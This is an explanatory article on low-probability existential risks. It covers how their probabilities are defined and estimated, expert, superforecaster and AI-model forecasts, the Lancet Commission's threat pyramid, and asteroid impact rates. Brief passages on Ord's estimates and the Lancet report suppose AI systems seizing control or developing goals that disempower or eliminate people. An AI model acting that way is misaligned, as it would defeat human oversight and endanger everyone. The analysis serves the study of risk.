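# Low-probability existential risks, and whether future technology can reduce them

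## What an existential risk is and what its probability means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Natural risks, such as a large asteroid striking the Earth or a supervolcano darkening the sky for years, would exist without any human technology. Other risks are human-made. Of these, researchers most often discuss nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), along with the remote possibility of a disastrous physics experiment. Humanity has never gone through an existential catastrophe, so nobody can work out the probability of one by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. People still publish probabilities, and readers need to know what event each one refers to in order to interpret it.

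### Extinction, collapse and catastrophes people survive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept, sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that the owner can endure, while a genocide is terminal for a whole people. The thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can endure it. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could achieve. A world war with conventional weapons, however horrible, would not qualify because humanity could eventually recover.

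Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, added two qualifiers to the definition. Extinction now counted only if it was "premature", and the potential that humanity might lose became a potential for "desirable" development. The first qualifier is easy to defend, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down (Greaves 2023, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*). The second requires a judgement about what is worth having, so Bostrom's list of cases is wide. Besides extinction, it includes a collapse without recovery, a future that reaches the highest feasible level of technology in a dismally flawed form, and a good future that later comes to ruin. It also includes a world where progress levels off for ever somewhat above today's level, which many people might not consider a catastrophe.

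In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The three kinds he describes are extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia.

"Permanent" is the difficult word in these definitions. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and rules for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but the takeover did most of the damage. If there were instead a slight chance of escape, and humanity did escape, the loss would not have been permanent, but the takeover would surely still have been the kind of event one would try to prevent for the same reasons. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large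 fraction of the future's expected value, meaning its value averaged over the ways things might go. They also concede that the competing definitions agree about most cases.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an event that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become, and an existential risk is the chance of one. *Democratising Risk* argues that any definition in terms of lost value ties the subject to one group's values, and that researchers should study what could cause a catastrophe separately from what would be bad about it. This objection is strong against "flawed" futures, because people will disagree about what counts as a flaw. It is much weaker against estimates of extinction or mass death, because people with opposed values can count the dead in the same way.

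A global catastrophe is less severe than an existential one, and proposed thresholds for it vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) mentions one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of 10% of the world's population. The main forecasting studies use 10% within a few years, which today means about 830 million people. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the 10 million threshold but not the 10% one.

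Even a nuclear war that killed 99% of people might not be an existential catastrophe. With today's population, it would leave 83 million people alive, and whether it counted as existential would depend on what they and their descendants managed to rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared such a war with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%.

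### Cause, threshold and period

Probability can mean a frequency, the share of past cases in which something happened. It can also mean a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) report in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that the second meaning dominates this field. This is hard to avoid, because there is no series of human extinctions to count. For Bostrom, the right degree of belief is the one an ideally reasonable observer would hold given the available evidence. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk because people could not rule out the danger at the time.

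A probability of existential catastrophe means little without the period it covers. The doomsday argument, for example, is a way to estimate how long humanity will probably last from how much of its history has already passed, assuming that people alive today come neither unusually early nor unusually late in it. The astrophysicist Richard Gott used it to estimate at most a 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now*, used another version and estimated a risk of about 0.2% a year. Gott's percentage is larger, but Simpson's estimate implies a much higher risk because it covers a single year rather than 5,100.

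Converting both figures to a risk per century makes them comparable. If the risk in each year is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the risk over the whole period is one minus that. At 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82, so the risk is about 18%. Gott's 2.5%, spread evenly over 5,100 years, comes to about 0.05% a century. The risk per century is therefore more than 300 times smaller for Gott's figure, even though 2.5% is about twelve times larger than 0.2%.

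Multiplying an annual risk of 0.2% by 100 gives 20% a century, which is close enough for many purposes, but this shortcut fails for larger risks. A risk of 2% a year comes to 87% a century, whereas multiplying gives an impossible 200%. The proper formula holds only if the danger is the same every year, which is reasonable for asteroids but much less so for a new technology whose danger may be greatest around the time it arrives.

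Simpson's estimate has been reported in three different ways. In the abstract, he gives a "global catastrophic risk" of 0.2% a year. In the body of the paper, he describes it as a risk of extinction and gives a 13% chance that humanity does not survive the 21st century (a constant 0.2% a year from 2016 to 2100 would give about 15%, so the figures match only roughly). Beard and colleagues list the same work as a 20% chance of not surviving the next century. A reader who saw these figures separately could easily mistake them for three estimates, and could think the one in the abstract was for something milder than extinction.

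Anyone estimating a risk needs to define its cause carefully because causes overlap. If someone uses an AI system to design a virus, the deaths could be counted under AI or under engineered pandemics, and a person who adds the two published figures may count them twice. Most estimates also assume that people will keep working to reduce the danger about as hard as they do now.

That leaves the threshold. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, splits the probability into two factors:

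*P*(existential catastrophe from an event) = *P*(the event happens) × *P*(its severity reaches the threshold, if it happens)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war this century is 10%. If half of all such wars would kill a tenth of humanity, the risk of a global catastrophe is 5%. If one in fifty would cause a collapse without recovery, the existential risk is 0.2%. Two people who agree on all the facts could therefore quote figures that differ by a factor of 25, because they define the risk differently. Baum follows Beard and colleagues in setting the threshold at the collapse of civilization. This is lower than Bostrom's or Ord's threshold, because a collapsed civilization may recover.

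An EA Forum commentary on Baum's paper adds that the threshold is itself uncertain, because nobody knows how many deaths or failed states would make recovery impossible. Suppose a war would kill 50%, 90% or 99% of people, each with equal probability. If humanity could not recover from losing 90%, the second factor in Baum's formula is two thirds. If it could recover from losing 90% but not 99%, the factor is one third. Someone who finds both thresholds equally likely should use one half. Better models of the war's effects would not remove this uncertainty, because it concerns what the survivors could do afterwards.

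### Combining risks and counting losses

Separate risks combine the same way as separate years. If three independent causes carry risks of 1%, 5% and 10% over the same century, the chance of escaping all three is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.846. The total risk is therefore 15.4%, slightly less than the 16% you would get by adding the three risks.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the same political conditions make several dangers more likely together, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives, because the bad outcomes tend to occur in the same futures. Interactions between dangers can also make the chance higher. A pandemic might leave a society too weak to survive a war it could otherwise have survived, and separate estimates for pandemics and wars may omit this possibility.

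Expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive is an expected loss of 830,000 lives. This figure is an average over many imagined repetitions, in each of which either everyone dies or no one does. It is useful for comparing a rare danger with dangers that kill people every year.

Bostrom gets far larger totals by counting people who do not exist yet. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people could live lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. This assumes that the value of a life does not depend on when someone lives it, or on whether that person would exist anyway. Greaves notes that it is much less clear how bad extinction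 would be on "person-affecting" views, which, roughly, judge an outcome by how it affects particular people. The 830,000 figure does not depend on that dispute, because it counts only people now alive.

### Four ways to reach a number

To estimate a risk's probability, researchers can divide the number of times an event has happened by the length of the record. They can break an unprecedented event into a chain of steps and multiply the probability of each step, given the ones before it. They can also argue from theory, with no data about the particular hazard, or ask people for their estimates.

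Each way of estimating the risk can go badly wrong. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of striking each year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records contains no strikes, and simply counting them would then give an estimate of zero. Records of near misses help correct this.

Estimating a risk as a chain of steps looks more objective than it is. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on altered influenza viruses starts a pandemic. Both use the same simple model, in which someone catches the virus in a laboratory and safety measures then fail, yet they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

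Simpson's method is an argument from theory. If *r* people have been born so far, he puts the chance that at most *B* more will be born at *B*/(*r* + *B*). About 100 billion people have been born, so the formula gives an even chance that at most another 100 billion will be, which would take roughly 700 years at 140 million births a year. The calculation uses no facts about weapons or viruses. Beard and colleagues think such arguments are weak as estimates, though possibly useful as a starting belief to revise in light of evidence.

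People's estimates of a risk depend a lot on how they are asked. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. He pressed them for a fundamental reason why not, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. After that, only one still called it impossible, and the group's answers showed a fair amount of agreement. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, do noticeably worse on questions more than 12 months ahead.

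Beard and colleagues collected 67 published estimates across 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. At that time, this included every source on AI. They also gave their own informal ratings of ten estimation methods on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the scarce evidence), handling of uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it) and utility for policy and communication.

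| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments from theory | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Past frequencies and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (working back from a disaster to the failures behind it) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (similar, but failures can depend on each other) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
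| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Opinions weighted by reliability | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Every method scores low or very low on at least one criterion, and Beard and colleagues conclude that none is best. They want more structured questioning, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of each other's reasons and then answer again. They criticize researchers more sharply than the methods, for repeating poor estimates when better ones exist and for leaving out their reasoning or uncertainty for fear of looking less credible.

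Baum found from the ratings that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results, so better estimates will generally take more work. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept this trade-off but think the field could still easily improve both ease of use and the quality of results. Their earlier review supports this with evidence that a single hour of training in probability makes people noticeably better forecasters.

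Baum also doubts that estimating a risk's probability is always worthwhile. In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), he argues that an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is good whatever the size of the risk. Beard and colleagues are concerned with actions that do have a downside, especially those involving dual-use technology, which can both protect people and harm them. Someone deciding whether to publish a method that would help both vaccine makers and weapon makers is weighing one risk against another, and needs at least a rough estimate of the size of each.

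## Which risks are ranked highest, and by whom

To decide which danger deserves the most effort, people need estimates for several dangers made in the same way. The best known are in a table the philosopher Toby Ord published in 2020. Researchers have since asked similar questions of experts and superforecasters and, in September 2026, of AI models. The answers are fairly consistent about which risks are the largest, but much less consistent about how large they are.

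### Ord's estimates for the next hundred years

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives his best guess at the chance that each cause will bring about an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
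| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemics that arise naturally | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The line for other human-made risks covers dystopias, nanotechnology, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments. Natural pandemics have their own line because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread. Humanity's long survival is therefore weaker evidence about the risk from pandemics than about the risk from asteroids.

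Ord's estimates for individual risks roughly match his total. If the causes are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999², or about 0.82. That leaves a risk of about 18%, close to Ord's total of 1 in 6, or about 17%. AI makes up more than half of the summed estimates. Eliminating the risks from nuclear war and climate change would lower the total by less than 0.2 percentage points. Natural risks contribute very little, since the total is about 1,700 times larger.

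Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size would leave most of the ranking unchanged. Engineered pandemics would still rank above nuclear war even if the first estimate fell to about 1% and the second rose to 0.3%, although AI and engineered pandemics could change places. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the table, questions whether a factor of three is nearly wide enough. The error could also be lopsided, since an estimate of 1 in 10 could be a hundred times too high but not a hundred times too low.

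According to the same commentary, Ord never defines "unaligned AI" precisely. He mostly discusses AI systems that seize control of the future, but he also mentions a gradual handover of power to AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. It is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes those two cases. Later studies include any catastrophe that AI causes, so their figures may cover a broader category than Ord's.

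### Why Ord now rates climate change lower

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reassessed four of these risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. Much had changed for pandemics and AI, but he saw no clear overall direction in the risk from either. He gave no new estimates, because his old ones were heavily rounded and he thought no risk had moved far enough to change them.

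Much of the existential risk from climate change lies in the worst cases, where warming far exceeds what scientists expect. Ord breaks the problem into three steps: how much carbon people emit, how much warming that carbon produces, and how much damage the warming does. The outlook for the first two has improved.

Climate scientists describe possible futures with standard paths called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), in which a higher number means a stronger greenhouse effect in 2100. Many of the direst predictions were based on the worst path, RCP 8.5. The world is clearly not on that path, and Ord places its course between the two lowest of the original four.

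The second step depends on climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. The doubling alone would add only about 1.2°C, but that warming puts more water vapour in the air and changes clouds, and these feedbacks add further warming that is hard to calculate. For some forty years, scientists thought the sensitivity was likely (a two-thirds chance) to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the science, has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. It also gives a 95% chance that the sensitivity is below 5°C.

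Emissions and sensitivity multiply each other's effects. As a rough rule,

eventual warming = climate sensitivity × log₂(final CO₂ concentration ÷ original concentration)

With a climate sensitivity of 3°C, one doubling of carbon dioxide produces 3°C of warming. With a sensitivity of 6°C, two doublings produce 12°C. Combinations of high sensitivity and high emissions like this used to account for much of the existential risk from climate change, but both now look less likely.

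People made the world safer by acting to lower their expected emissions, whereas the narrower range for sensitivity is a discovery that the worst cases were always less likely than scientists had feared. The bottom of that range also rose from 1.5°C to 2.5°C, so there is less hope of very little warming. Ordinary climate damage could therefore look as serious as before even though the existential risk has fallen. Ord reports no similar advance on the third step, the damage that a given amount of warming would do.

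Ord raised his estimate of the risk from nuclear war for three reasons. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to fighting each other. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026 with no replacement in sight. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk, pulled out. Ord had kept his original estimate low partly because he knew of no established way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, and larger arsenals would weaken that reason.

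On pandemics, he contrasted the remarkable speed of COVID-19 vaccine development with weak spending on defences afterwards. On AI, he welcomed new government interest but worried about the race between the largest technology companies. He took some comfort from the fact that language models, unlike the game-playing systems that led the field when he wrote the book, are not inherently agents pursuing a goal. But he expected people to turn them into agents, and companies have since done so.

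### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Ord's table gives one person's judgement, while the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gathered many people's between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarizes the results. The organizers recruited superforecasters and experts in fields related to existential risk to forecast catastrophes from nuclear weapons, disease and AI, along with dozens of shorter-term developments. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which matches the institute's total of 169. The experts came from several fields, so only some of them specialized in any one risk.

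Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored soon enough to reward the best forecasters, the organizers experimented with bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. They hoped that exchanging arguments would bring the two groups' views closer together, and that they could later use the records to learn whether good short-term forecasters hold distinctive views about the long term.

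| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The median superforecaster put extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, lower than for either AI or nuclear war.

The rows for single causes may not add up to the row for any cause, because each row is a median. Suppose three forecasters each see a 3% risk from a different cause and none from the other two. The median forecast is then zero for each cause but 3% for the total.

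Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters throughout. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. In their extinction forecasts, however, the ratio is similar for both risks, with the experts' figure about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. This fits the institute's finding that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from participants' general sense of how fragile humanity is, rather than from anything particular to AI.

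Months of argument changed few minds. Participants who later discussed the tournament on a forum blamed the format as well as the subject. They had argued through written comments in teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. Another thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

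The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement has long treated existential risk as a priority. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to spend months forecasting it, so their 6% estimate may be higher than a typical group of specialists would give. One forum reader suggested testing this by recruiting academics from unrelated fields for the same amount of work and seeing whether those who volunteered also gave high figures.

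Another difficulty is that people handle very small probabilities badly. In a companion survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the organizers asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they asked for percentages. Someone who feels that a risk is tiny may answer 1% when thinking in percentages but 1 in a million when thinking in odds. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, since experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

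### How accurate the forecasters have been so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

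Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the other group. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
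| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts had expected more change than superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate only where change was fast.

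Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. This is a serious limitation for the study of existential risk, because a rule that predicts no catastrophe each year will have a perfect record until the first one occurs.

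The accuracy check cannot show which group is right about 2100, because all the correlations between accuracy on the short-term questions and worry about the long-term risks were close to zero. The errors about AI are a good reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates of AI risk if they gave low ones because powerful systems seemed a long way off. But a mathematics score is little reason for a change by those who expected powerful systems soon and thought people would keep them under control.

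### What experts and AI models forecast in 2026

More recent forecasts separate the speed of AI progress from the danger it brings. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the organizers asked about the chance of a global catastrophe, measured by deaths over five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

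The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a regularly updated set of forecasts made by AI models. The system puts the questions to four leading models and takes the median of their answers (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The first published figures date from 10 September 2026.

| Chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
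|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models, no scenario given | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050 and 2100, the experts' figure is five times higher if progress is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both attributed this to governments and societies having less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen along the way. Some expected smaller disasters to force governments to take protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Most thought such disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

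The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. The share depends partly on how people assign causes. Some respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the dangers other than AI were substantial on their own.

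When given no scenario, LEAP's experts put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, half of what the XPT's experts gave in 2022. The lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two panels contain different people and the earlier one drew heavily on a community already concerned about extinction. The change of panel may well have affected the figure more than the events of the four years between them.

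The AI models forecast higher risks than LEAP's experts. Their median forecast is a 19% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and their median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is three times the experts' figure. These medians are fragile because each is based on only four models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The best models now match superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions, but accuracy on questions that resolve soon is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100, for models and people alike. The models were also trained on human writing that includes many published estimates of these risks, so their forecasts are hardly an independent check on those estimates.

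Some people inside AI companies give much higher figures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of a 25% chance, but accounts differ on what he meant. Anderson quotes him as saying that things could go "really, really badly", which could cover many outcomes that people survive, while the Forecasting Research Institute presents the same figure as a chance of extinction.

### How the Lancet Commission reached 17 threats

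Public health researchers have considered nuclear war alongside obesity and poor schooling. The medical journal *The Lancet* announced a Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health in December 2022, and its members presented their report in Berlin on 11 October 2026. They included such different threats because they wanted to find the largest causes of future ill health that governments could still do something about.

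The commissioners began with hundreds of possible threats. HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* (2026), a Greek news report, lists the three criteria a threat had to meet to count as catastrophic. It had to be capable of causing at least a billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) by 2100, there had to be enough data to model it, and policy had to be able to make a real difference. A DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. A billion DALYs is roughly the toll of two COVID-19 pandemics.

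The commissioners measured each threat by the difference in DALYs between a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, both modelled from 2025 to 2100. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls this the "amenable" loss, meaning the part that policy could prevent. The commissioners then arranged the threats in a pyramid. At the top are nuclear conflict and malicious AI, the two they judged capable of causing human extinction by 2100. Below them are 15 others, including climate change, naturally occurring pandemics, smoking and air pollution.

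According to *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026), the commissioners left asteroids and supervolcanoes out of the top level because they thought them too unlikely to matter this century, though they accepted that both could in theory cause extinction. They also omitted mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, because nobody has created it yet and they considered it too early to quantify the danger.

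The commissioners had to rely on other people's forecasts to quantify the risk from malicious AI. Anderson reports that they used forecasts from the XPT, including the superforecasters' estimate of about 0.4% for extinction and the AI specialists' 3%. The Commission's concern about AI therefore doesn't independently support the XPT's forecasts. It also rests on forecasts from 2022 by people who underestimated how fast AI would advance. The commissioners noted how widely the forecasters disagreed and called the estimates for AI theoretical, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*.

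The name "malicious AI" is misleading because the category includes a risk that requires no human malice. It covers people who use AI to design biological weapons or attack hospitals and banks, but a passage from the report in Common Dreams shows that it also covers loss of control, in which AI systems develop goals of their own that lead them to disempower or eliminate people.

The dangers that could end humanity are not the largest by the Commission's measure. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* (2026) gives an avoidable loss of 10.4 billion DALYs for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict, after allowing for how unlikely they are, compared with 23.1 billion for obesity. The extinction risks can rank lower because the count stops in 2100. If humanity died out in 2099, the count would include one year of lost health and leave out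 every later generation. On Bostrom's view of future people, that omits nearly all of the loss. An editorial in *The Lancet* says the aim was to prompt action, not to rank the threats, which is a reason to hesitate before treating the totals as a ranking.

Climate change has a much smaller avoidable loss, at 1.89 billion DALYs, which is the difference between the losses at about 1.8°C and 4.4°C of warming. The researchers say the true burden could be greater because they left out some effects, such as those of migration. Their worst case is also well below the extreme warming that accounted for most of Ord's concern. The figure supports the view that climate change is a grave threat to health, but it does not show whether climate change could be an existential threat.

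### Where the rankings agree and where they clash

Ord and the Lancet Commission both rank human-made risks far above natural ones. This ranking is more robust than the individual figures. If Ord had overestimated the human-made total a hundredfold, the corrected figure would still be about 1 in 600, well above his 1 in 10,000 for natural risks. The superforecasters were much less worried than Ord, but their estimate for extinction from AI is still 38 times his estimate for all natural risks. Their estimate for engineered pathogens, however, is 0.01%, the same as his for natural risks.

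Nuclear war's place in the rankings is more contested. Ord considers an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely as one from nuclear war, while the median superforecaster considered extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. Ord's estimate of 0.1% for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%, but his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times theirs. Some of this gap arises because Ord counts collapses without recovery as well as extinctions and looks about twenty years further ahead. But his broader definition could explain most of the gap only if nearly all of the pandemic risk he sees came from catastrophes that leave survivors.

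The tournament's experts rated nuclear war a higher risk than Ord did. Their estimate of 0.55% for extinction alone is more than five times his estimate for all the existential catastrophes nuclear war might cause. The Lancet Commission ranked nuclear conflict at the top partly because of how its members categorized the causes. They counted biological weapons designed with AI under AI, and did not list engineered pandemics separately among the 17 threats. If they had combined all engineered pandemics into one category, the top of the pyramid might have held three threats.

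Ord, the experts and the superforecasters all rank AI above nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but Ord's estimate of 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Some related XPT questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

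## Asteroid and comet impacts

About 66 million years ago, an object roughly 10 km across struck what is now Mexico, and most scientists think the impact ended the age of the dinosaurs. Impacts are the best understood of the natural risks, because astronomers can count the objects that might hit the Earth and calculate where the known ones will be for the next century. People also have some ability to prevent impacts, at least when the object is small and is found long in advance.

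### How a large impact kills

A rocky object 10 km across, arriving at 20 km a second, carries as much energy as about 65 million megatons of TNT. The blast and heat kill everything near the point of impact, and a strike at sea also causes tsunamis. Most of the deaths happen farther away and more slowly. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) describe the worldwide effects in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*. The impact throws out hot debris, which rains down far from the crater and starts fires on several continents. Dust from the crater, soot from the fires and sulphur compounds then block sunlight, and the surface cools. In the worst cases it becomes too dark for photosynthesis, so plants die, followed by the animals that depend on them. Acid rain, and heavy metals from the object, add to the damage. How many people survived would depend largely on whether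 they could produce food without sunlight, as it would in a nuclear winter.

Researchers have little data on these effects, so they rely on evidence from ancient impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear weapons tests, and the size thresholds are therefore rough. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) gives 1 km as the size above which an asteroid could alter the global climate and threaten civilization. An asteroid between 140 m and 1 km could devastate a region or a continent and kill millions, and one between 50 m and 140 m could destroy a city. Researchers usually put the threshold for human extinction at around 10 km, by analogy with the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The analogy is loose, since some small mammals and birds survived that impact without stored food or the ability to plan.

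### Counting craters and asteroids

Scientists estimate how often impacts happened in the past from craters on the Moon, because weather and the movement of the crust erase most craters on Earth. They count the craters on a patch of the Moon's surface, find the age of the rock and work out how many craters of each size form in a given time. A 1 km asteroid leaves a lunar crater about 20 km wide, and about 20 asteroids hit the Earth for each one that hits the Moon.

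Astronomers must estimate how many of today's asteroids telescope surveys have missed. If a new search detects 100 asteroids of a certain size and 90 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue probably contains about 90% of all asteroids of that size. *NEOMOD* (2023) explains that this reasoning requires every asteroid to be equally easy to detect, and that dark asteroids are harder to detect than bright ones. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which dark asteroids make up a quarter of those of any given size but only 2.5% of a sample selected by brightness.

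To correct for such biases, they simulated asteroids on many orbits and calculated what share the Catalina Sky Survey, a large telescope survey in Arizona, would have detected. They could then scale up the survey's real detections. To convert brightness into size, they used infrared measurements of 428 asteroids, because an asteroid's heat is a better guide to its size than the light it reflects.

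| Diameter | Estimated number near Earth's orbit | Average time between impacts | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 830 | 640,000 years | 96% |
| Over 140 m | 20,000 | 20,000 years | 38–55% |
| Over 10 m | 6.5 million | 40 years | Under 1% |

The numbers and intervals come from Nesvorný and colleagues, who also estimate that an asteroid over 5 km across hits Earth about once every 33 million years. The 96% comes from the Global Challenges Foundation, and Nugent and colleagues collected the estimates of 38% to 55%. The last share is based on the total of about 40,000 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes reported in Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* (2026).

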